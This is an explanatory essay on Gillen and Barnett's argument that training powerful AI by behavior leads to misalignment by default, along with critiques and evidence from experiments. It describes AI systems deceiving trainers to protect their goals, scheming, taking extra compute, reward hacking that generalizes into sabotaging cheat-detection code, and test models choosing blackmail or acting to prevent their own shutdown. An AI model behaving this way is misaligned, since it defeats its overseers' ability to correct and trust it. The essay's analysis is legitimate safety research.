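# Gillen and Barnett's argument that misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcome of training powerful AI

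## What does the report claim, and how is the argument built?

In January 2024, Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett published *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*. Both were researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They argue that an AI able to do large-scale scientific research will probably pursue goals nobody wanted it to have if developers build it with current training methods. They expect this to end in human extinction or in people losing all control over the future. Their argument is about systems much more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they granted that the AI of 2024 seemed neither dangerously capable nor dangerously goal-directed.

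### The authors and MIRI

The report was published on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers post much of their work. Gillen's profile page there lists it as a 57-minute read, posted on 26 January 2024. Gillen and Barnett had both worked on a small team under Vivek Hebbar at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, known for its bleak view of advanced AI. Another member recalled in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) that the team started in September 2022 with Hebbar, Barnett and Kwa, and that Gillen joined shortly after January 2023.

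Gillen has since left MIRI and does independent alignment research. Barnett began in technical alignment and moved to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which works on the technical side of regulation, according to his MIRI staff page. He was still on that team on 16 December 2025, when he and Brewer invited applications to a new programme in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (2025).

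Gillen and Barnett state that the report's views are their own and not those of MIRI or anyone else there, though Lisa Thiergart, who ran MIRI's research program, managed the project. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, also listed the report among the institute's highlights and called Gillen and Barnett MIRI researchers. The report's tone differs from MIRI's. In an overview of the danger, MIRI writes that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive government policy response soon. Gillen and Barnett are "fairly confident" of most individual claims, but think it likely that some sections contain mistakes and plausible that such mistakes would dramatically change their conclusions.

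### The terms of the argument

Gillen and Barnett use "behavioral training" to mean any method that runs a model, gives feedback on its output and uses that feedback to update the model. Developers of language models rely on two such methods. In next-token prediction, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the correct fragment more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers don't write a goal into the model by hand in either method.

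Gillen and Barnett use "goal" to mean a fairly simple description from which an observer could work out what an agent is likely to do, including what it would do if it had other opportunities. Saying that an AI has a goal in this sense implies nothing about whether it has feelings or consciousness. A misaligned AI is one whose behavior fits goals that differ from its makers' intended goals by enough to cause bad outcomes.

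Philosophers and AI researchers divide goals into terminal ones, which an agent wants for themselves, and instrumental ones, which it wants as a means to something else. A student may want a degree only as a way into medicine, or may want it for its own sake. Someone who watches the student revise for exams can't tell which. Training feedback that depends only on behavior can't separate the two kinds of goal either, and much of the report's case against current training rests on this limit.

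The results of training also have to carry over to what comes afterwards. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an AI's training and those it meets later. For example, a diagnostic model trained on images from one hospital's scanners may do badly with images from another's. Many shifts, like this one, come from outside the AI, but Gillen and Barnett worry most about those that arise when the AI itself picks up new knowledge and skills as it works, and so considers plans unlike any that its training rewarded or punished.

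Researchers also separate two ways in which training can go wrong. Outer alignment is the problem of rewarding the right thing. For example, if the people who score answers prefer flattery, training will reward flattery. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what training rewarded, since a system pursuing something else could do equally well in training. Gillen and Barnett focus mainly on inner alignment and treat the outer problem briefly, because others have described it well. They argue that developers who knew exactly what to tell the AI to do would still have no safe way to make it do that.

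The whole argument depends on the last term, "hard task". A hard task has an enormous number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed. The person who sets it can define it only by its outcome, and doing it involves new and varied obstacles. In Gillen and Barnett's example, baking a cake from exact instructions is not outcome-oriented, but being told to produce a cake and having to work out the steps is more so. Both are far smaller than the tasks they have in mind, such as curing cancer, the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, which took three years to design and produce the atomic bomb. The report uses "powerful AI" to mean a program that can do such tasks autonomously. It need not be superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability in all areas.

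### The chain of premises

Gillen and Barnett advise readers who reject one of their assumptions to treat each section as a separate conditional argument that explains why the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold.

1. If developers build AI that can do hard tasks, people will try to use it for them.
2. If an AI can do hard tasks, it is approximately consequentialist: its behavior is well described as choosing actions to bring about some future outcome despite obstacles.
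3. If the task is novel science, the AI must keep learning new facts and skills as it works, largely under its own direction.
4. If developers made such an AI by behavioral training, that training did not fix its goals, and the goals it ends up pursuing are very unlikely to be the intended ones.
5. If the AI has unintended goals, human oversight, even with the help of other AI systems, will not make it both safe and useful enough to speed up research greatly.
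6. If people use it anyway, it is likely to escape their control, and the pursuit of its unintended goals will be catastrophic for them.

Gillen and Barnett present their opening premise as an assumption and try to argue for everything after it. The claims about consequentialism and continued learning are meant to follow from the nature of hard tasks alone, whatever method produced the AI. Training enters only at the fourth step. A critic therefore has to show that a system that does the work of a Manhattan Project could be both valuable and safe. Pointing to an existing model that is useful and has no significant goals is not enough, because Gillen and Barnett agree that an AI can be both valuable and safe when it does something like writing relatively simple code.

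The argument holds only if all six steps do, so the probability that it holds is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each assessed on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gave each step 90 percent would end up at about 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power), and at 80 percent a step the figure drops to 26 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since Gillen and Barnett don't assign probabilities to their steps. In the fourth step, on training, they list several ways an AI could end up with the wrong goals, and any one of them is enough. Doubt about a single mechanism therefore weakens that step only a little, whereas doubt about whether capable AI must be goal-directed at all would undermine nearly everything that comes after.

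The argument is also aimed at several AI companies' plans to use early AI systems for alignment research, in the hope of learning how to make later, stronger systems safe. Gillen and Barnett name OpenAI's Superalignment team as the most prominent case and suppose that groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar strategies. They believe that useful alignment research, by which they mean speeding up the human effort thirtyfold, is itself a hard task. If so, an AI able to do it would already pose the problem it was meant to solve. They add that their main six-step argument does not depend on this belief, and they are right, because the steps would apply equally well to an AI working on cancer.

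### What "default" and "fundamental advances" mean

Gillen and Barnett use "default" to mean the outcome they expect, though not an inevitable one, if AI development continues on its present course and behavioral training remains the way of making AI. They expect this outcome even if developers take significant countermeasures such as close monitoring. They explain that many of their claims are about what is unlikely: an AI made in this way, with particular capabilities, is unlikely to have some desirable property. They do not claim that an AI with that property is impossible. A commenter called Simon objected under *Without fundamental advances* that an AI could produce good scientific theories without aiming at any effect on the world, much as a chess program aims at nothing beyond the board. Gillen conceded that a safe AI scientist could exist in principle, but he and Simon disagreed about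 whether anyone would get one without knowing how to ask for it.

"Fundamental advances" is harder to define, because Gillen and Barnett expressly decline to speculate on what these might be. An exchange in the comment thread gives a hint. A critic who had skimmed the report thought developers might be able to correct an AI's goals with "okay interpretability tools", meaning passable methods for reading what goes on inside a model. The critic supposed that this would take decent progress but nothing fundamental. One author replied that using such tools to check whether an AI has the intended goal, and to guide its training based on the result, would already count as a fundamental advance over standard techniques.

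That sets the bar lower than most readers of the title would guess. It makes the thesis more believable, since it now covers only developers who keep training by behavior without a reliable view of the result, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute. If a company did produce a powerful and well-behaved AI, a defender could always find something in the method to call an advance. The thesis is easiest to test as a claim about a method, that feedback on outputs alone will not give a powerful AI the intended goals. This reading fits Gillen and Barnett's first request to developers, which is to stop trying to build powerful AI by behavioral training, though they do not expect anyone to listen.

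### Earlier arguments and the report's reception

Little of the raw material was new, and the authors say where it came from. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already explained why training might produce a goal-directed system without settling its goals; Gillen and Barnett start from the difficulty of the tasks instead, and add that the goals may be unstable as well as wrong. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also multiplies out a chain of premises, but they spend more effort on why trained AI would be misaligned and how it could get round countermeasures. MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a list of separate difficulties, which they wanted to replace with one connected argument. (Yudkowsky, too, denies that alignment is impossible in principle, and guesses that with a textbook from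 a hundred years in the future people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.)

The report replies to optimists where their objections bear on its argument, rather than one by one in a separate chapter. For example, it has a paragraph on whether an AI's goals might be too modest to threaten anyone, and a few pages on having AI systems monitor each other. Gillen and Barnett chose the arguments that had mattered in disagreements with people they regularly talked to, so the selection is uneven. A critic who had skimmed the report complained that it hardly engaged with recent research on AI control, the attempt to get safe work out of AI that may be misaligned. One author agreed that the report had not been meant to answer that research in detail, and said that a fuller response was still on the to-do list.

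Other readers were more positive. One, with the username plex, called the report "plausibly the most rigorous explanation of the core reasons to expect doom" and suggested a catchier title, "Catastrophic Misalignment is the Default". Five days after publication, somebody borrowed the report's title for a post about dictators and monarchs who try to control large countries. Later posts on the forum linked to the report, including *Training AI agents to solve hard problems could lead to Scheming* in November 2024, a February 2025 list of the technical safety research that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, and *Varieties of Doom* in November 2025. These links show that people in the field knew the report, but not that they were persuaded by it.

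In a retrospective comment on *Without fundamental advances*, Gillen stands by the arguments but says they do not seem to have spread the beliefs behind them very far, and that most alignment research still misunderstands the main difficulties. Gillen partly blames the writing, saying that the sections on hard tasks, consequentialism and learning were so long that they kept people from reaching the most important section, on training, and that at least half of the words could be cut. Gillen also agrees with plex that the title is "crazy" and admits to never being able to remember it.

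## Why would an AI that can do novel science pursue outcomes of its own?

Gillen and Barnett infer what kind of AI could do novel science from what the science requires. Nobody can write out the steps to a cancer cure in advance, so an AI that finds one must choose its actions by their expected results and learn things along the way that nobody taught it. These claims are the second and third premises of their argument.

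### What makes a task hard

Someone who asks an AI for a cancer cure can give it only a test of success, like someone who orders a cake without providing a recipe. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* suggests testing whether the treatment removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

The obstacles in a hard task must also be new and varied. Gillen and Barnett place novelty on a scale from copying training data, through finding Go strategies nobody has played, to inventing special relativity from scratch. Obstacles are varied when they call for many different skills. Someone designing a fusion rocket, for example, may have to test a supplier's steel and, if it is poor, renegotiate or find another supplier. Much of the work also has to happen in order, because later steps depend on earlier discoveries. Their examples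 of tasks this hard include the Human Genome Project, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They accept that difficulty is a matter of degree, so there is no exact point at which an AI becomes powerful in their sense.

### Outcomes and constraints

An AI's goals can concern future outcomes or its own near-term actions. Gillen and Barnett call goals of the latter kind constraints, and they define the difference with mutual information (MI), which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an outcome goal, they write:

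MI(a_0..t ; g | s_t..t+k) ≤ ε

Here a_0..t stands for the AI's actions from the start up to time t, s_t..t+k for the state of the world over a short period after that, and g for the AI's internal representation of the goal. The vertical bar means "given that we already know", and ε is a small number. An observer who knows the future state learns almost nothing more about the goal from the earlier actions. In chess, the final position shows whether White has given checkmate, and a list of the earlier moves adds nothing.

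For a constraint c, the formula becomes:

MI(s_t..t+k ; c | a_0..t, s_0..t) ≤ ε

The new symbol, s_0..t, stands for the states of the world while the AI was acting. An observer who knows what the AI did, and in what circumstances, learns almost nothing more from later events about whether it met the constraint. For example, a witness who lied under oath broke the rule against lying whether or not the jury believed the story.

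Gillen and Barnett's definitions are a little loose. They introduce g as the goal, but their verbal explanation of the formula refers to whether the AI achieved the goal. The two readings differ when an agent fails. Someone who runs for a train and misses it ends up on the platform, but their running is much better evidence of what they wanted than where they ended up. The formula is sound if g means success, and the rest of the argument depends only on the rough distinction.

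Many goals combine an outcome with constraints, as chess combines checkmate with the rules for moving pieces. Gillen and Barnett allow that a powerful AI could have constraints, but they claim that the pursuit of outcomes would drive most of its problem-solving. They see the danger in an AI that has the wrong outcome goal and lacks constraints its makers meant it to have.

### Why stored answers are not enough

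An AI could in principle get past obstacles by looking up plans it stored during training, but it might need an enormous number of them. Suppose, to use an example that is not Gillen and Barnett's, that a project may run into any of 20 obstacles, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If the right plan depends on the whole combination, an AI that relies on stored plans needs over a million of them, while an AI that waits to see which obstacles arise has to work out only one. This advantage is much smaller if the obstacles don't affect each other, because 20 separate fixes then cover every case. In research, however, obstacles often do affect each other. For example, a laboratory that loses its funding and its best instrument in the same month can't simply combine the fixes for each loss.

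A company with enough computing power might pay for a bigger store of answers, but Gillen and Barnett also point out that it couldn't store answers to a kind of problem that never came up in training. An AI that keeps aiming for an outcome can at least try to understand a new obstacle and find a way around it. They also argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to some goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind.

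An AI can pursue outcomes without planning perfectly. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but be unable to get up from the ground, and an AI may likewise cope with some surprises and not others. It may also make poor trade-offs, such as accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Humans often give up before reaching their goals, yet they pursue outcomes well enough to have reshaped the world. Gillen and Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, pursued outcomes in this sense only on tasks close to its training and often failed when it met new obstacles.

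### Why the AI has to direct its own learning

Some skills a research project needs don't exist when the project begins. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling, because they needed them for the bomb. Nobody could have trained an AI in these methods beforehand.

Gillen and Barnett also use the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who discovered how the movement of ions produces a nerve impulse. The discovery depended on the observation that some squid have extremely large axons, the long fibres that carry nerve signals. Their size made a new technique possible, in which researchers put electrodes inside the axon to measure the voltage across its membrane. They couldn't have done this in smaller cells. A supervisor who listed useful things to learn at the start of the research might well have left out the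 anatomy of squid.

A human could choose what the AI learns next, but would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities. The research would then go only about as fast as the human could understand it, even on ideas that lead nowhere. As a compromise, the AI could ask its supervisors to train it in a particular skill. If they agree without understanding the problem, the AI is still directing its own learning, although they could refuse a request that looked obviously harmful.

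Gillen and Barnett have in mind an AI that makes research thirty times faster, which means it does about 97 percent of the work. They accept that a human can stay in charge of the AI's learning for some tasks, but they show that an AI can't learn under close human direction and still work far faster than human researchers.

### From finishing a task to having goals

So far the argument describes an AI that works towards an outcome somebody gave it. The claim that an AI will pursue outcomes of its own goes further, and the wording of *Without fundamental advances* sometimes obscures the difference. Gillen and Barnett set out to show that a powerful AI will be capable of pursuing outcomes, and conclude that people should model it as doing so. But an AI could be capable of pursuing outcomes without pursuing them.

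Gillen and Barnett also use "goal" in two ways. In their list of definitions, it means a simple description that lets an observer predict behavior. In their discussion of outcomes, it means a representation inside the AI. A description can predict behavior well without matching anything inside. A plant on a windowsill behaves as if it wanted light, but it bends because the cells on its shaded side grow longer. However, a plant can deal with very few kinds of obstacle, and an AI that got past hundreds of different ones would probably have something inside that kept track of the outcome. That outcome could still be the one set by its current assignment, and change with the next.

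Gillen discussed this problem with a forum user called mattmacdermott in a 2024 dialogue, *Context dependent consequentialism*. They consider an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning project, and agree that it must set objectives, make plans and revise them. But mattmacdermott thinks it might do all this with only the computing power it was given. It could know how to break into a server and take over more chips, yet never consider doing so, because its training taught it to combine the habits of human researchers, and those habits didn't include theft. A system may use only some of its knowledge when it plans. For example, it might choose chess moves by searching ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

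Gillen replied that research depends on a very general habit of noticing that something is missing, finding out how to get it, and using it. An AI that had practised this in thousands of settings would probably apply it to computing power too. Gillen claimed that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than seeking computing power does. mattmacdermott had no immediate refutation and wanted to think about it. Gillen admitted that "different" was not well defined and that there should be a better way to justify the claim.

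The example is more convincing about what an AI could do than about what it would try to do. An AI that can solve new research problems could very likely work out how to get more chips. Whether it would try depends on what else it learned, and developers can penalise theft in training as well as reward good research. An AI that stole chips to finish its project would still be pursuing the goal its users set, by means they didn't want. That would be dangerous, but it would not show that the AI had a lasting goal of its own.

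Later in the dialogue, Gillen agreed that things other than goals can shape what an AI does, and that training can introduce some of them. Gillen and mattmacdermott still disagreed about whether these influences would last. Suppose training gives an AI a preference for one scientist's style of research. Gillen expects that after six months the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and try to have more of them. The preference would be more likely to survive if it were part of the AI's goal. Gillen and mattmacdermott published the dialogue unfinished.

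In the retrospective comment on *Without fundamental advances*, Gillen now starts the argument from the claim that certain kinds of task require an AI whose beliefs correspond to reality, rather than from a claim about goals. Gillen thinks the two versions amount to the same thing, but finds that people read too much into the one about goals. The newer version is easier to accept, because a scientist with false beliefs about how cells work won't cure cancer, whatever that scientist wants. But it also implies less about an AI's motives, since an AI could understand the world very well and use that understanding only for the task it was given. The argument about training therefore has to establish more.

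### Can constraints make up for the wrong goals?

Joe Carlsmith thinks developers can get a good deal of safety without giving an AI the right long-term goals. Carlsmith argued this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, in an essay about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have strange motives, and that a powerful AI that pushed slightly wrong long-term goals to the limit would leave a world of almost no value to humans. But Carlsmith thinks developers don't need an AI they would trust to run the world, only one that follows instructions and turns down chances to deceive people, resist being shut down or take power.

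In Gillen and Barnett's terms, these motives are constraints, because they apply to actions. Carlsmith argues that they leave more room for error than long-term goals do, since the AI has to refuse harmful options only in the situations it encounters. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they don't process images quite as people do and can be fooled by specially altered pictures.

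Gillen and Barnett argue that simple rules, which they call shallow constraints, tend to fail when a capable planner looks for ways to reach an outcome. An AI that may not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A ban on actions that look like killing would do little to stop a determined murderer, and legal systems instead define murder by its result, the killer's intent and the causal link. Deeper constraints, such as a ban on manipulating someone, are easiest to state in terms of outcomes, such as whether a conversation made the person's beliefs less true. A rule that can withstand a search for loopholes therefore starts to resemble a goal about outcomes.

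Carlsmith concedes part of this. An AI with some long-term goal might take the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest plan its rules don't forbid. Carlsmith also thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives to refuse power, and would want to move on from that situation quickly.

An AI that cares about the purpose of a rule has no reason to look for a way around the rule, so loopholes matter less. It might still come across a harmful plan that no rule covers while looking for a good one. Gillen accepted in the dialogue that an AI with firm constraints could exist and remain stable, but thought that giving it those constraints would be about as difficult as giving it the right outcome goal. If so, the disagreement with Carlsmith is mostly about how well training can teach constraints, and we can't settle that from the nature of hard tasks.

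### The mathematics of 2026

When Gillen and Barnett wrote, no AI had done anything on the scale of proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles worked on for seven years (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it gives the best possible bounds on how many primes there are up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the correct statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof.

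*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that the method also settles the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about a wider family of functions.

The Riemann hypothesis clearly meets part of the definition of a hard task, because there are enormously many possible arguments and people could describe success exactly without knowing how to reach it. Judging by Alpöge's letter, the work was also novel. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, linking a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length X, the chain would have length √X, which Alpöge expected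 to astonish other mathematicians.

However, Claude did not direct the whole project. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the proof took extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and believes that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's letter supports the first point, since he chose the approach, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done without him.

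An earlier attempt is better evidence of self-direction. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches, while the humans did little more than tell it to keep going. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the function's zeros. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product of the request, and says Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

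The August run fits well with Gillen and Barnett's description of approximately consequentialist behavior. Claude kept working towards an outcome through hundreds of failures and organised much of the work itself. The run also fits mattmacdermott's picture of an AI that pursues an outcome within a task, because the goal came from Anthropic and Claude invited outside checks when it had results to check.

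Mathematics is a weak test of variety, because proving a theorem takes many techniques but no laboratory work, patients or negotiations with suppliers. Gillen and Barnett can't easily dismiss the Riemann proof as too narrow, since they used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example themselves, though mainly to show how much work they had in mind. A cancer project would be a fuller test, because the AI would have to obtain equipment, money and people's cooperation, and would have many more chances to do so in ways nobody wanted.

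## Why would training fail to give the AI the intended goals?

An AI that can pursue an outcome past hundreds of obstacles would be much less worrying if training had given it the right outcome, or firm constraints on how to pursue it. Gillen and Barnett doubt that behavioral training can do either, because a model can behave the same way for many different reasons. They use the term "degree of freedom" for any way an AI's goals could differ without changing its behavior in training. They describe seven ways an AI could end up with unintended goals, and say the list is incomplete.

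### Seven routes to unintended goals

What an AI does depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, so training can change its behavior by changing either. Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI that is learning to solve hard puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. Its overseers catch it cheating and give it a low score. They hope it has learned that cheating is wrong, but it may only have picked up a false belief, for example that the hack doesn't work. Both lessons produce the same behavior in training. But an AI that does research has to correct its false beliefs, and once this one finds out that the hack works, it no longer has a reason to avoid it.

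Training may also add a constraint as an outer layer around the AI's main goal, leaving the goal itself unchanged. Suppose an AI is being trained to make money legally and ethically. It steals from someone's bank account, and training penalises the theft. The AI might then start wanting to make money honestly, or it might still just want money and gain a separate mechanism that rejects actions resembling theft. In the second case, it could get around the mechanism on a later task by hiring people to break the law for it. Gillen and Barnett compare such a mechanism to a fear of heights, which people try to overcome when it stops them from getting what they want.

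Some AI systems might have goals that change over time. For example, a puzzle-solving AI could adopt the description of each puzzle as its goal, which would work well as long as the tasks were short and similar. During a long project, it might come across a passage that merely looks like a puzzle description and start pursuing that instead. Gillen and Barnett think an AI whose goals shift a lot would most likely stop working. They worry about one that stays competent, as it would need to do to complete a hard task.

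Even a stable goal may generalize badly after a distribution shift, because the training data don't determine how it ranks new kinds of plans. Gillen and Barnett give no worked example of this. They accept that training is more likely to get simple goals right, and expect more trouble with complicated ones.

Training can also make an AI value something that was only useful for reaching its intended goal. An AI that runs a factory does better if it has influence over the employees, so training may reward the pursuit of influence along with good management. The AI could come to want some power over humans for its own sake. This would be only a small part of its goal, since a stronger desire for power would sometimes have hurt its performance. But it could matter if the AI later got an easy chance to gain far more power.

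An AI that has unintended goals and understands how training works might deceive its trainers. It would behave well so that they didn't change its goals, and act on those goals once it was confident that doing so was safe. In that case, the trainers would learn very little about its goals from its good behavior.

The last route is a flawed reward, known as the outer alignment problem. An AI that exploits raters' biases or mistakes in a scoring program gets a higher score than one that does what its trainers meant, so training strengthens the wrong behavior.

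### Is one failure enough?

Gillen and Barnett argue that any one of these failures would make an AI misaligned, so developers have to avoid them all. They don't estimate how likely each failure is. As an arbitrary example, if seven independent failures each had a 20 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8^7, or about 79 percent. If the failures were fully correlated, so that all or none occurred, the chance would stay at 20 percent. If each had only a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 30 percent even if they were independent, so the length of the list matters less than whether some of the failures are fairly likely.

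The routes are probably not independent. False beliefs, outer layers and changing goals all depend on training producing a patchwork of mechanisms that happen to work together. Gillen and Barnett expect this because they think a trained AI will be messy inside, like humans and other products of evolution. If they are wrong, all three routes become less likely. Deception adds little to the chance that something goes wrong in the first place, because an AI has no reason to hide its goals unless they already differ from the intended ones. But it would make the other errors much harder to find and correct.

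An unintended goal also does harm only if it affects what the AI does. For example, a factory manager with a slight liking for influence might never act on it. Whether small errors in an AI's goals are harmless depends on how hard the AI pursues those goals.

### The objection to counting goals

The seven routes support a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are unintended goals that fit the AI's behavior in training. Joe Carlsmith had earlier made such an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. He argued that many goals could lead an AI to scheme, but that an AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward without scheming.

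In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the others, so nearly all such functions get most of the others wrong. Yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen.

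Some networks fail on new data even though they are very similar to ones that succeed. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some on purpose by rewarding networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. In one comparison that Belrose and Pope cite, ordinary training led to a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, while nearby networks that did almost perfectly on the training data scored below 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. So training does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the training data. A common explanation is that it favors simple functions, because many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple function than any particular complicated one.

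One commenter on the essay tried to repair the counting argument by giving simple possibilities more weight. The weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But the simplest goal, which might be something like making everything black, would still be terrible for an AI to have. And an AI with almost any goal could do well in training if it understood its situation and behaved well on purpose. The commenter conceded that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if we rule out this kind of scheming.

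That concession is a problem for Gillen and Barnett, because Gillen has described their argument about training as a generalization of Carlsmith's counting argument that relies somewhat less on intentional scheming and more on "the biology-like messiness inside of a trained agent". The commenter's defence therefore helps mainly with the deception route. For most of the other routes, Gillen and Barnett need evidence that training produces messy, unstable minds, but they mostly offer analogies with humans and invented examples.

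Unlike a network that adds numbers, a very capable AI would keep learning and growing after its training ends, in ways that depend on details its training left open. Gillen thinks people usually overlook this. A preference for simple functions isn't much help in predicting how such an AI would change over months of research, but it also isn't a reason to expect the changes to be bad.

A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which another commenter raised, gives some support to both sides. They trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there, an unintended goal that fitted the training behavior. But when they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin rather than follow one of the countless stranger rules that would also have fitted.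 Developers can easily fix an ambiguity like this once they know about it, but in a hard task they may not know what to vary.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained AI would have an inner goal that drives the rest of its behavior. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for operations and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through an enormous number of plans, it would find ones that fool the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a good reason not to assume that every wrong goal leads to clever scheming. But a system that failed this way couldn't do a hard task, and Gillen and Barnett make claims only about systems that can.

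### The comparison with selective breeding

MIRI's writers often compare training with natural selection, which favored humans who had more children, yet humans invented condoms. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, Christiano thinks they would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of things humans do now. He also thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might not fail until it produced humans far more capable than anyone alive today.

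A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, replied that selection controls only the traits that somebody checks. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. A gazelle would never guess how a tiger looks to a human, and AI developers likewise don't know which traits they are blind to. The staff member added that breeders start with a familiar animal and can change it only so much, whereas an AI could turn out much stranger than any dog.

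Another participant in that discussion thought that developers have more control than breeders, since they can train a model on billions of examples of what they want. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. This participant agreed that AI could well kill everyone, but thought the real difficulty was choosing the right examples. On this view, MIRI needs to show that the simplest goal that fits the examples is bad, not just that many goals fit them.

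The breeding comparison weakens any general claim that selecting for behavior can't produce dependable motives. But Christiano's more hopeful case depends on friendly overseers who keep checking each generation as it becomes more capable, whereas an AI of the kind Gillen and Barnett describe would gain many of its new abilities mid-project, under its own direction.

### Evidence from trained models

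Anthropic has tested how well good behavior carries over from one situation to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues put models, mainly the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option 22 percent of the time, averaged over the three dilemmas.

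They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI refusing to do harm in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then used refusals in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. The AI refused in both sets of transcripts, so correct actions alone taught the model much less than correct actions with good reasons, as Gillen and Barnett would expect. But the reasons were also part of the model's output, so the more effective training was still behavioral.

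The best results came from examples of an AI giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, which looked quite different from the test. About 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this advice improved the model's test results as much as some 85 million tokens of refusals that gave reasons. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader audit. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

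These results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the seven routes, since the model applied to its own conduct what it had learned about giving advice. They don't test whether good motives would survive years of self-directed research. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out situations where Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and that they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

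Researchers at Anthropic studied that problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. But it also began to reason about harmful goals and to cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

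The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not become malicious elsewhere. So the same behavior in training led to very different conduct afterwards, depending on how the model had understood it. This strongly supports the claim that a model's behavior in training does not determine its motives, although the developers could influence which motives it acquired.

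### Alien goals or recklessness?

Of these results, the sabotage looks most like the behavior of an AI with its own goals. In most of the other misconduct, the AI seems to have gone too far in trying to complete its assignment. For example, one model in the blackmail test reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown because its primary goal was to serve American interests, a goal the testers had given it.

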